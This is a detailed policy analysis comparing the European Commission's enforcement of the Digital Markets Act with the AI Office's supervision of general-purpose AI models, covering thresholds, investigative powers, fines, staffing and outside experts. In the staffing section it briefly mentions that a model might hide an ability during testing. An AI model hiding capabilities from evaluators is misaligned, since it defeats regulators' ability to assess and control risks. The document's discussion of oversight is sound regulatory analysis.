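# The European Commission's enforcement of the Digital Markets Act as a model for the AI Office's oversight of general-purpose AI

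## Why the Commission enforces both laws itself

The European Union mostly leaves its member states to enforce its laws. National authorities investigate companies, decide whether they have broken the rules and fine them. For a few laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, does all of this itself, which lawyers call direct or central enforcement. It has long done so in competition law. It also does so under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on a few very large online platforms, and under one chapter of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. That chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products by other companies.

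The AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and has held enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Anyone who wants to predict how it will use them has to reason from an older regime, and the DMA is an obvious candidate. The Commission enforces both laws, its powers under them look comparable, and Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are subject to both.

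### What the two laws require

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) aims to keep digital markets "contestable and fair". Roughly, a market is contestable if newcomers have a realistic chance against the incumbent, and fair if the incumbent cannot dictate one-sided terms to the businesses that depend on it. The law responds to a worry that a few companies have become the route by which everyone else reaches customers. The Commission designates such a company as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position. Size thresholds mostly determine which companies qualify. The law's duties apply to a gatekeeper's core platform services, such as a search engine or an app store. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026),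 seven gatekeepers had 23 core platform services between them at the end of 2025. They were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

The DMA lists what gatekeepers must and must not do. A gatekeeper may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent, or rank its own products above similar ones from rivals. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, allow rival app stores onto its operating system, and give other companies' devices the same access to a phone's features that its own devices have. Under ordinary competition law, the Commission has to investigate at length, after the event, and show that a company's conduct affected competition in a defined market. The DMA's duties apply whether or not anyone can show such an effect.

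The GPAI chapter has a different aim. It applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a GPAI model, or have it developed, and place it on the EU market. They must all document their models for the authorities and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. (Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.) Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models (legally, "GPAI models with systemic risk") must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists the harms in question: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, damage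 to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

The DMA governs how a powerful company treats other businesses and its users, while the heaviest GPAI duties require a company to investigate and address the dangers of its own product. Those duties do not depend on market power, so a start-up with few customers can owe them if its model is advanced enough.

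The timetables differ too. The Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and the DMA gave them six months to comply, so their duties became binding in March 2024, when the Commission already had its enforcement powers. GPAI providers have had binding duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not compel them to comply and held talks with them instead. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a question-and-answer page, the Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and says they will continue, perhaps more intensely, now that it has its powers. Most of the relevant providers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can follow to show that they meet their duties.

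### Why lawmakers chose central enforcement

When the Commission proposed the DMA, it compared three designs, all with itself as the enforcer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)842* (2020) dismisses national enforcement in one sentence, saying a decentralised model "does not seem to be a conceivable alternative". The companies operate across the continent, separate national enforcement would risk splitting up the single market, and there would be too few gatekeepers to justify a network of authorities. Several countries had already begun writing their own platform rules, which was a large part of why the Commission wanted an EU law.

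In the preamble to the Digital Markets Act, Parliament and the member states made the Commission the "sole authority empowered to enforce" the law. National competition authorities may investigate a suspected breach and report their findings, but only the Commission decides whether to open a case.

Lawmakers gave a different reason in the AI Act. In recital 162, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they assigned GPAI enforcement to the Commission to "make best use of the centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level". This argument is more fragile than the DMA's, which rested mainly on the fact that gatekeepers operate across borders. Expertise in GPAI is scarce, and whether the Commission has it depends on whom it manages to hire.

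The rest of the AI Act shows how national enforcement might have gone. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, as distinct from models, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to name them. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. Lawmakers have since centralised enforcement further. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, widened the AI Office's exclusive remit over AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and extended it to AI inside very large online platforms.

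### The lesson of the data protection law

Commentators who favour central enforcement usually point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities enforce. In cross-border cases, these authorities have to cooperate through a "one-stop shop", in which the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead. For several of the largest American platforms that country is Ireland, so a complaint filed in Vienna can depend on the Irish authority.

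The results have disappointed many people. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that fragmentation across 27 countries slowed enforcement, and that some authorities have drawn criticism for thin resources and inconsistent application. De Gregorio and Vicinanza, in *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation*, cite findings by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that some authorities lack the money and staff to enforce the law effectively. They also warn of forum shopping, where companies settle under whichever regulator suits them, and describe a dispute that shows how badly cooperation can go. In a case on targeted advertising, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, for a binding ruling. It followed the ruling, then sued the Board for exceeding its powers. The EU's General Court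 dismissed the case in 2025.

The complaints about GDPR enforcement were that it was divided among national authorities and that those authorities had too few staff. Central enforcement is sure to fix only the first problem. With a single enforcer, companies cannot seek out a lenient regulator, and regulators cannot sue one another. But the Commission can be as short of staff as a national authority. If the GDPR's problem was mostly money, moving enforcement to the Commission will solve it only if the EU pays for more people.

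National enforcement also has more advantages than the GDPR's reputation suggests. A national authority knows the local market, works in the complainant's language and is easier to reach. As De Gregorio and Vicinanza note, EU lawmakers accepted in the preamble to the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online content and user safety, that national authorities may be better placed to handle individual breaches with no wider significance. The authorities of 27 countries can also together assign far more people to a problem than one directorate in Brussels can. Kullas, in *Digital Markets Act*, a brief for the think tank cep, accepted that EU-level enforcement would keep the rules uniform but still wanted national authorities involved to keep procedures moving.

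The strongest argument against central enforcement is that it creates a single point of failure. The Commission is a political body that also deals with trade and foreign policy, and those concerns could shape which cases it brings. If it puts off fining an American company for such reasons, no other authority can fine that company under the DMA. National enforcement is uneven, but it lets some authorities act when others don't. De Gregorio and Vicinanza observe that authorities in Italy, France and the Netherlands have been active in fields where others lagged.

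These objections to central enforcement apply only partly to GPAI models. Local knowledge probably matters little, since a model is much the same product across the EU. The manpower argument is also weak, because few national authorities have people who can evaluate an advanced model. Relying on a single enforcer still creates a single point of failure, and this matters more where the harm would be large and sudden.

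### The analogy as an argument

The case for treating the DMA as a guide to the AI Office comes down to three steps:

1. Central enforcement has made the DMA effective.
2. The AI Office resembles the DMA's enforcer in the respects that made it so.
3. Therefore the AI Office will probably work similarly.

There is some evidence that companies have changed their conduct under the DMA, and this is the easiest kind of evidence to find. For instance, the Commission credits its regulatory dialogue (continuing talks in which it presses a company to change without a formal infringement decision) with a tool that moves a user's data between Android phones and iPhones. But the Commission is assessing its own work here, and a better transfer tool does not by itself show that the market has become more contestable. Rivals' market shares, the experience of business users and court rulings on the Commission's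 decisions would be stronger evidence.

Even if the DMA works better than the GDPR, that would not show that central enforcement is the reason. The DMA also binds seven companies, while the GDPR binds almost everyone who handles personal data, and the DMA's duties are unusually concrete. Any of these differences could explain better results, and nobody has tried the DMA with national enforcers for comparison.

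Whether the AI Office's oversight resembles DMA enforcement depends on which features make DMA enforcement effective. The obvious candidates are legal powers, staff and political independence, which can be examined through the legal texts, the budgets and the way the Commission handles cases. Lawmakers did not take the resemblance for granted. In the July amendments, they told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

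A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA often hurts an identifiable business, which knows what happened and has good reason to complain. A GPAI provider that does a poor risk assessment, however, may hurt nobody until something goes wrong. Companies that build on a GPAI model can complain to the AI Office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But a customer who is happy with a model may have no way of knowing that its provider tested it badly, and has little reason to report it.

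Even if both premises hold, the conclusion generalizes from a single case, so it matters whether the DMA is the right case to pick.

### The Digital Services Act as a rival precedent

Christoph thinks the closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the DSA rather than the DMA. The DSA's strictest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to society, take measures to reduce them and submit to audits.

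The AI Act requires something similar of providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, but the DMA has no such requirement. Apple, for example, does not have to estimate under the DMA the danger that its App Store poses to the public. An official with an iPhone can check whether a rival app store runs on it, but checking whether a company has properly assessed the risk that its model will help someone make a pathogen means judging the quality of evidence, most of which the company holds. Some DMA duties, such as offering "fair" terms of access, also require judgement. The July amendments directly link the AI Act's risk rules to the DSA's, since the assessment of an AI system embedded in a very large platform now starts from the platform's DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit.

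The DMA is a better match than the DSA for who enforces the GPAI chapter. The Commission alone enforces the DSA's risk duties, but it shares enforcement of very large platforms' other duties with national authorities, which can act if it has not opened a case. It does not share enforcement of the DMA or the GPAI chapter in this way. The DMA is therefore more useful for understanding what happens when no other authority can do the work, although the DSA is more useful for understanding the kind of work the AI Office faces.

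The Commission moved quickly in the DSA's first year but imposed no fines. The duties of very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph argues that the proceedings mattered even without fines, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. That is plausible, but Christoph offers no figures to support it.

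By this standard, a first year without fines would be normal for the AI Office, but one without any formal proceedings would be harder to reconcile with the precedent, especially since providers had already been under binding duties for twelve months when the powers took effect. Christoph also points out, however, that the DSA team started with a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases, so a slow start at the AI Office could be due to a shortage of people as easily as to reluctance.

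## The legal powers compared

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion runs a popular app store and also develops an advanced AI model. The Commission suspects it of blocking rival app stores, which would break the DMA, and of barely testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, which would break the AI Act. The Commission would handle both cases, but it would need different evidence for each and could impose different remedies.

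### Who the laws cover

Under Article 3 of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain size thresholds. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it.

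The European Commission's annual report on the DMA shows that the thresholds do not settle every case. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had passed the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission agreed in February 2026. It can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a market investigation. It opened two such investigations in November 2025, into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace until fewer than 10,000 remained, and the Commission ended Marketplace's designation.

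The AI Act's procedure is similar, but it starts from a single technical number. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text with the changes marked. Under Article 51, a GPAI model with "high impact capabilities" is classed as a model with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore pass the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments.

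Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. Unlike a gatekeeper, a model that meets the capability test needs no designation decision. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

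The AI Act's threshold for training computation becomes outdated faster than the DMA's thresholds for turnover and users. Inflation slowly lowers the real value of the turnover threshold, but 45 million users will be roughly a tenth of the EU's population for a long time. A fixed amount of computation becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities every year. As chips get cheaper, unremarkable models pass the threshold, and as training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models below it. Developers can also make a model more capable by having it use more computation when it answers, which the threshold doesn't count.

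But the AI Act's measure is also easier to replace. The European Commission has said that it could raise or lower the threshold or add others. It would do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months. Under the DMA, it can adjust only how it counts users and turnover, not the thresholds themselves. The DMA also has a closed list of ten types of core platform service, so lawmakers will have to amend the law to cover any new kind of gateway that fits none of them.

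### From a duty to a breach

In the app store case, the Commission can start from Article 6(4) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to let users install rival app stores and use them effectively. If it is unclear how a gatekeeper should comply with a duty in Article 6 or 7, Article 8 lets the Commission adopt a specification decision. It adopted two for Apple in 2025, setting out how the iPhone's operating system must work with other companies' smartwatches and similar devices, and how those companies can ask for access. A specification decision carries no fine, but a gatekeeper that ignores one can face the same fines as if it had broken the duty itself.

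The AI Act has nothing so precise for the biological weapons case. Article 55 requires the company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify how many tests to run, who should run them or how low the risk must be. The Code of Practice fills in much of this, but it is voluntary. In the preamble to the July amendments, EU lawmakers described such codes as having "limited legal effect". A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard from the European standards bodies) is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but a provider that follows a code is not.

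The July amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The closest remaining power to a specification decision is in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission write binding common rules if the AI Office judges the Code inadequate. These rules would apply to all providers instead of spelling out what one company must do.

To prove a breach of Article 55, the Commission has to establish what an adequate assessment would have involved and show that the company's fell short. Showing that the company departed from the Code is not enough. The standard also changes over time, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", so a test that was good enough in spring may be too weak by autumn. A company outside the Code may lawfully choose another method, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate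 means of compliance".

This difficulty does not affect every AI Act duty. If a provider publishes no summary of its training content, does not notify the Commission, or appoints no representative in the EU, the failure is about as easy to prove as a blocked app store. The AI Office will probably win early cases more easily on these duties than on the quality of a risk assessment, even though the risk assessment matters more for safety.

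### Gathering evidence

Under Article 21 of the DMA, the Commission can demand documents, data, algorithms and information about tests. It can also interview people who agree to talk (Article 22) and inspect a company's premises (Article 23), where officials can copy records and ask staff to explain how a system works. An inspection might, for example, find emails in which managers discussed how to discourage users from installing rival app stores.

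The Commission has no power to inspect premises when overseeing GPAI models. It starts with a request for information under Article 91. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Before requesting access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

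*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for GPAI models, lets the European Commission request access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. Officials can ask for the same access as the company's own employees, and for the means to inspect and alter the state of the system while they interact with the model. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, after checking for ties to any provider, including contracts in at least the previous 12 months.

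The DMA has no equally detailed procedure for testing a product from the inside, and in the biological weapons case such testing is probably more useful than an inspection. But an evaluation that shows what a model can do may not show what the company knew. If employees had warned that the company was skipping important tests, the AI Office could request their messages but could not search for them itself. It would have to rely on the company to answer honestly, which helps explain why the AI Act's maximum fine for a misleading answer is so high.

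### Stopping the conduct

If the Commission concludes that a company is blocking rival app stores, it first sends the company preliminary findings and hears its reply. It can then adopt a non-compliance decision under Article 29, order the company to stop and fine it. If the Commission adopts three such decisions against the company within eight years, it can open a market investigation into systematic non-compliance under Article 18. The investigation can lead to a temporary ban on buying other companies or to structural remedies, such as an order to sell part of the business.

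Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so paperwork alone is not enough. The Commission cannot break up a provider under the AI Act or take a dangerous product off the market under the DMA. This difference suits the harms each law addresses, since selling off a subsidiary would do little about a model that helps people make weapons.

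The AI Act makes it easier than the DMA does to settle a case by agreement. In a structured dialogue under Article 93 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often offer changes to avoid a formal finding against them. Article 25 of the DMA also allows binding commitments, but only in an investigation into systematic non-compliance.

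Both regimes also allow interim measures in emergencies. Under Article 24 of the DMA, the Commission can order them once it has opened proceedings, if business users or consumers face serious and irreparable damage. Under its procedural rules for GPAI, the Commission can order them even before it opens proceedings, if there are urgent public-interest grounds and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

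This AI power has a weaker legal footing than its DMA counterpart. Parliament and the member states wrote Article 24 into the DMA, while the Commission itself adopted the GPAI rule, under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements and safeguards. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the rule only specifies when it may do so.

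The AI Act also lacks a way to put steady pressure on a provider that refuses to comply. Under Article 31 of the DMA, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate each day until a company complies. The corresponding AI Act articles on models, which the July amendments left unchanged, authorise only fines. The procedural rules set time limits for "periodic penalty payments", but those limits do not create a power to impose them. A provider that valued staying on the market more than the maximum fine might refuse to withdraw its model, and the Commission would then need a new decision to increase the pressure.

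### AI systems and the rules still in draft

The AI Office has much broader powers over the AI systems that it alone supervises. These are systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on its own group's GPAI model. Article 75, as amended in July, leaves some of the second kind to national authorities, including systems for critical infrastructure, the courts and various regulated products.

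For the systems in its remit, the new Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers close to the DMA's. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can make commitments binding, impose periodic penalties, and withdraw or recall a system. If the company in the example offered a chatbot based on its own model, officials could inspect its offices to investigate the chatbot but not the underlying model. Article 75a lets them use the evidence only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to allow its reuse in a case about the model. The company would surely object that such reuse evades the limits on model investigations.

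The July amendments limit what the AI Office can enforce with these powers for now, because they postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, cases about AI systems will mostly concern prohibited practices and transparency.

The Commission is also setting separate procedural rules for models and systems. The rules for models entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission published a draft of the rules for systems for comment on 12 October, and *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. On 19 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*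 (2026) still described them as a draft, and there was no sign of adoption by early December.

The two sets of rules are much alike. In both, the Commission has five years to fine a company after an infringement ends. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Under the rules for models, court proceedings can extend that limit, and even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, so a provider cannot use the dialogue to delay until the period expires. Both sets also restrict access to the Commission's file. In a model case, the company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts redacted, but only its outside lawyers and experts see the full file. The Institute broadly supported the draft for systems but asked for better protection of third parties that supply information.

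### Fines for a company with €100 billion in turnover

The table below shows the maximum fines the company in the example would face. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover unless otherwise stated.

| | DMA | AI Act: GPAI models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a main duty | €10 billion (10%) | €3 billion (3%) | €3 billion (3%), or €7 billion (7%) for a prohibited practice |
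| Similar breach within eight years | €20 billion (20%) | no higher maximum | no higher maximum |
| Misleading information | €1 billion (1%) | €3 billion (3%) | €1 billion (1%) |
| Continued refusal to comply, per day | €13.7 million (5% of average daily turnover) | none | €13.7 million (5% of average daily turnover) |

The daily figure comes from dividing €100 billion by 365, which gives €274 million, and taking 5% of that. Over a year it would add up to €5 billion, more than the maximum fine for a breach involving a model. The wording for AI systems could also be read literally as 5% of a year's turnover every day, or €5 billion a day, but a court is unlikely to interpret it that way.

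Article 101, which Prighter's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, sets one maximum fine of 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether a model provider breaches its duties, gives incorrect or incomplete information, ignores required measures or refuses access. Christoph is wrong to give a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or refusing access. A provider that lies to hide a poor risk assessment therefore risks as large a fine for the false answer as for the assessment, and the false answer is much easier to prove.

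The DMA sets the higher maximum fine for a very large company, but the AI Act's maximum can be higher for a small one. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million under the AI Act, which is 30% of its turnover, although the Commission would have to keep the fine proportionate.

### Complaints, alerts and courts

Under Article 27 of the DMA, anyone can report a gatekeeper to the Commission or a national authority, but neither has to follow up. The AI Act gives companies that build on a GPAI model a firmer position, with a right to complain under Article 89. The Commission does not have to open proceedings in response, but if it does, it must let them comment before it closes the case.

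National authorities can prompt cases under both laws but cannot decide them. Under Article 41 of the DMA, three member states together can ask for an investigation into whether a company is a gatekeeper, and one alone can ask for an investigation into systematic non-compliance. Under the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority, which checks products for safety, can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. If the authority asks about a system in the AI Office's remit, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

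The Scientific Panel has no close counterpart in the DMA. Its independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert can lead to a designation or an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators. Few outsiders have a reason to complain about a poor risk assessment, so an expert alert may be the only outside warning the AI Office receives.

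Companies can challenge decisions under either law at the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They can annul other decisions, such as a designation or the withdrawal of a model, but cannot replace them with their own, and they usually allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

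Court cases are slow compared with AI development. The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance lost at the General Court, and its appeal was still pending when the Commission reported in May 2026. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. But if a dispute over an AI model took that long, the provider would probably have replaced the model before the judges ruled.

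### Cooperation first, punishment last

*The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act* (Tzanaki and Nowag, 2026) describes three levels of compliance under the DMA. In self-compliance, a gatekeeper devises its own solutions, reports on them every year and maintains an independent internal compliance team. In cooperative compliance, the Commission improves those solutions through regulatory dialogue or a specification decision. Enforced compliance, with formal findings and fines, is the last resort. This approach comes from the theory of "responsive regulation", in which a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if persuasion fails.

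The AI Act provides for a similar gradual escalation. Providers can sign the Code, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue before each of its main steps, and commitments can end a case without a fine. Early practice is consistent with this approach. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, calls supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative".

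But Tzanaki and Nowag's defence of the DMA model depends on its duties being closed, which they argue allows its procedures to be open and flexible. The AI Act mostly lacks closed duties. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper and the Commission may discuss how to let in rival app stores, but not whether to. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider and the Commission would also discuss how much testing is enough. A provider that knows its model better than the Commission does could use the talks to lower the standard, and outsiders might find this hard to detect. The DMA offers some protection against this, because third parties can comment on gatekeepers' proposals and attend public workshops. The AI Act does not require anything similar for its structured dialogues.

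The AI Act also gives the Commission fewer intermediate sanctions than the DMA does. If a gatekeeper stalls, the Commission can add daily penalties, then larger fines for repeat breaches, and eventually structural remedies. With a model provider, it can hold a dialogue, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or remove a product that millions of people may use. If officials are reluctant to remove a model, providers may conclude that they can drag out the talks.

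In an emergency, however, the Commission can skip the milder steps and order a model off the market before opening proceedings. Persuasion works well enough for a badly designed choice of app stores, where rivals lose some customers during a few months' delay, but it is a poor first response to a model that is already helping someone make a weapon.

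## Staff, expertise and political independence

The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market only if its staff find out that the model is dangerous and its political leaders are willing to act. The DMA teams and the AI Office are both short of staff and answer to the same leaders. The AI Office has the harder staffing problem because few people know how to test an advanced model.

### The DMA teams

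The Commission's competition department (DG COMP) and its digital policy department (DG CONNECT), which also houses the AI Office, share enforcement of the DMA. A reliable headcount for the DMA is hard to find because officials have mostly discussed the shortage of staff. In April 2025 Olivier Guersent, then head of DG COMP, said his department was more than 200 people short of the staff it needed to enforce the DMA and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law on companies that receive money from governments outside the EU. According to *'Grossly understaffed' EU competition enforcers must prioritize, Guersent says* (Comte, 2025), the department was depleting other teams to cope. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites the same report for a 76% shortfall in DMA supervision alone.

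These figures imply that DG COMP probably had no more than about 60 people working on the DMA in spring 2025, plus whoever worked on it in DG CONNECT. The DMA's part of the staffing gap can't be larger than the whole gap of about 200 people. If all 200 were missing from DMA work, and that was 76% of the staff it needed, DG COMP needed about 263 people for the DMA and had about 63.

Complaints about the pace of enforcement continued into 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its April review of the DMA, acknowledges that some respondents found enforcement not firm or fast enough. Two days later, the European Parliament's resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) called for "a significant reinforcement of staffing".

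The DMA teams do have experience, because many of the law's duties grew out of old competition cases, and DG COMP has spent decades building such cases and defending them in court. Its €2.4 billion fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service survived the final appeal in 2024. But Zenner and Koomen point out that the appeal ended more than seven years after the decision, and that the conduct continued throughout. Officials who worked on such cases know how to write a decision that judges will uphold, but they may also have learned to work slowly.

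### The AI Office

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put the AI Office's staff at 145 in July 2026. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The other 73, about half the staff, did work other than supervising companies. They were in four units, which the European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists as robotics, innovation policy, health, and "AI for Societal Good".

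Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Each unit has roughly that many staff, so Touzet probably counted only one, while the official's figures cover both. Touzet's count is too low if it leaves out the safety unit, whose staff test models. The combined figure overstates the number of investigators, because the Office also has to write guidelines and help national authorities apply the Act.

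Reports conflict on whether more staff have arrived. McNeil's (2026) *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by the Associated Press on 31 July, stated that the Office "is now expanding" by 38 people. A day earlier, Soares had reported that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* supports Soares. It reported that the Commission had advertised about 40 contract posts and expected them to become available during 2027, so the Office began enforcement without them.

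These posts will also come with extra work. In its slides for national officials, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission asked for 53 full-time posts to handle the AI systems that the July amendments later added to the Office's remit. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38. It also estimated that national authorities would need 117 people for the same work. If that is right, centralising the work saves a good deal of labour, but the new recruits may do little to strengthen the supervision of models.

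A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision alone by 2030, more than twice the current size of the two units combined. The Commission's planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement ahead, according to Christoph's summary of the report's reasoning. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission that the Office's resources did not appear to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

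### Staff per company

Zenner and Koomen estimate that 10 to 14 companies would need close supervision over GPAI models and data processing. They propose ten staff per company, the ratio planned for the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise 40 financial groups with about 400 people. The table uses their estimate for the AI Office and the count of seven gatekeepers for the DMA.

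| | Staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, DG COMP only (2025, rough ceiling) | 63 | 7 | 9 |
| AI Office, compliance and safety units (2026) | 72 | 10–14 | 5–7 |
| AI Office, safety unit only (2026) | 38 | 10–14 | 3–4 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 | 160 | 10–14 | 11–16 |
| AMLA (planned) | 400 | 40 | 10 |

On these numbers, the AI Office looks somewhat less well staffed than the DMA teams, but not hopelessly so. Only half of AMLA's staff, or five per company, will supervise companies directly, so the AI Office could claim that its staffing is in line with AMLA's.

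Staff who enforce the DMA are not interchangeable with those who oversee general-purpose AI. A competition lawyer can learn the DMA's rules on app stores in a few weeks, but learning to tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test takes longer. A gatekeeper's app store stays recognisably the same from one year to the next, while a leading AI developer may release several models in a year, each of which needs new tests. The DMA teams also have gatekeepers' rivals to try out compliance measures for them.

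The AI Office has hired some technical experts, but hiring more is difficult. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which the British government freed from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the Office's staff left to join it in 2025.

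Funding is a problem for both enforcers. Neither the DMA nor the AI Act's GPAI chapter lets them charge the companies they supervise, so they depend on the EU budget. Under the DSA, by contrast, very large platforms pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Campaigners asked for a DMA fee as soon as that law's duties took effect, in the Balanced Economy Project's *Urgent Call for Strict Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2024).

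### Help from outside

The AI Office can use outside experts where it lacks expertise. The Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, first met shortly before enforcement began. The European Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The role includes helping with model testing. The Office can also pay contractors to carry out individual evaluations.

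The sixty experts are nearly as numerous as the enforcement staff, but they only advise the Office, do not work for it full time, and also serve national authorities. Contractors add testing capacity, though Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many of those who are qualified have presumably worked for or with AI developers. Strict conflict-of-interest checks by the Commission would shrink this already small pool, while loose checks could let former contractors judge the companies they worked for. Zenner and Koomen raise this worry about digital regulators in general.

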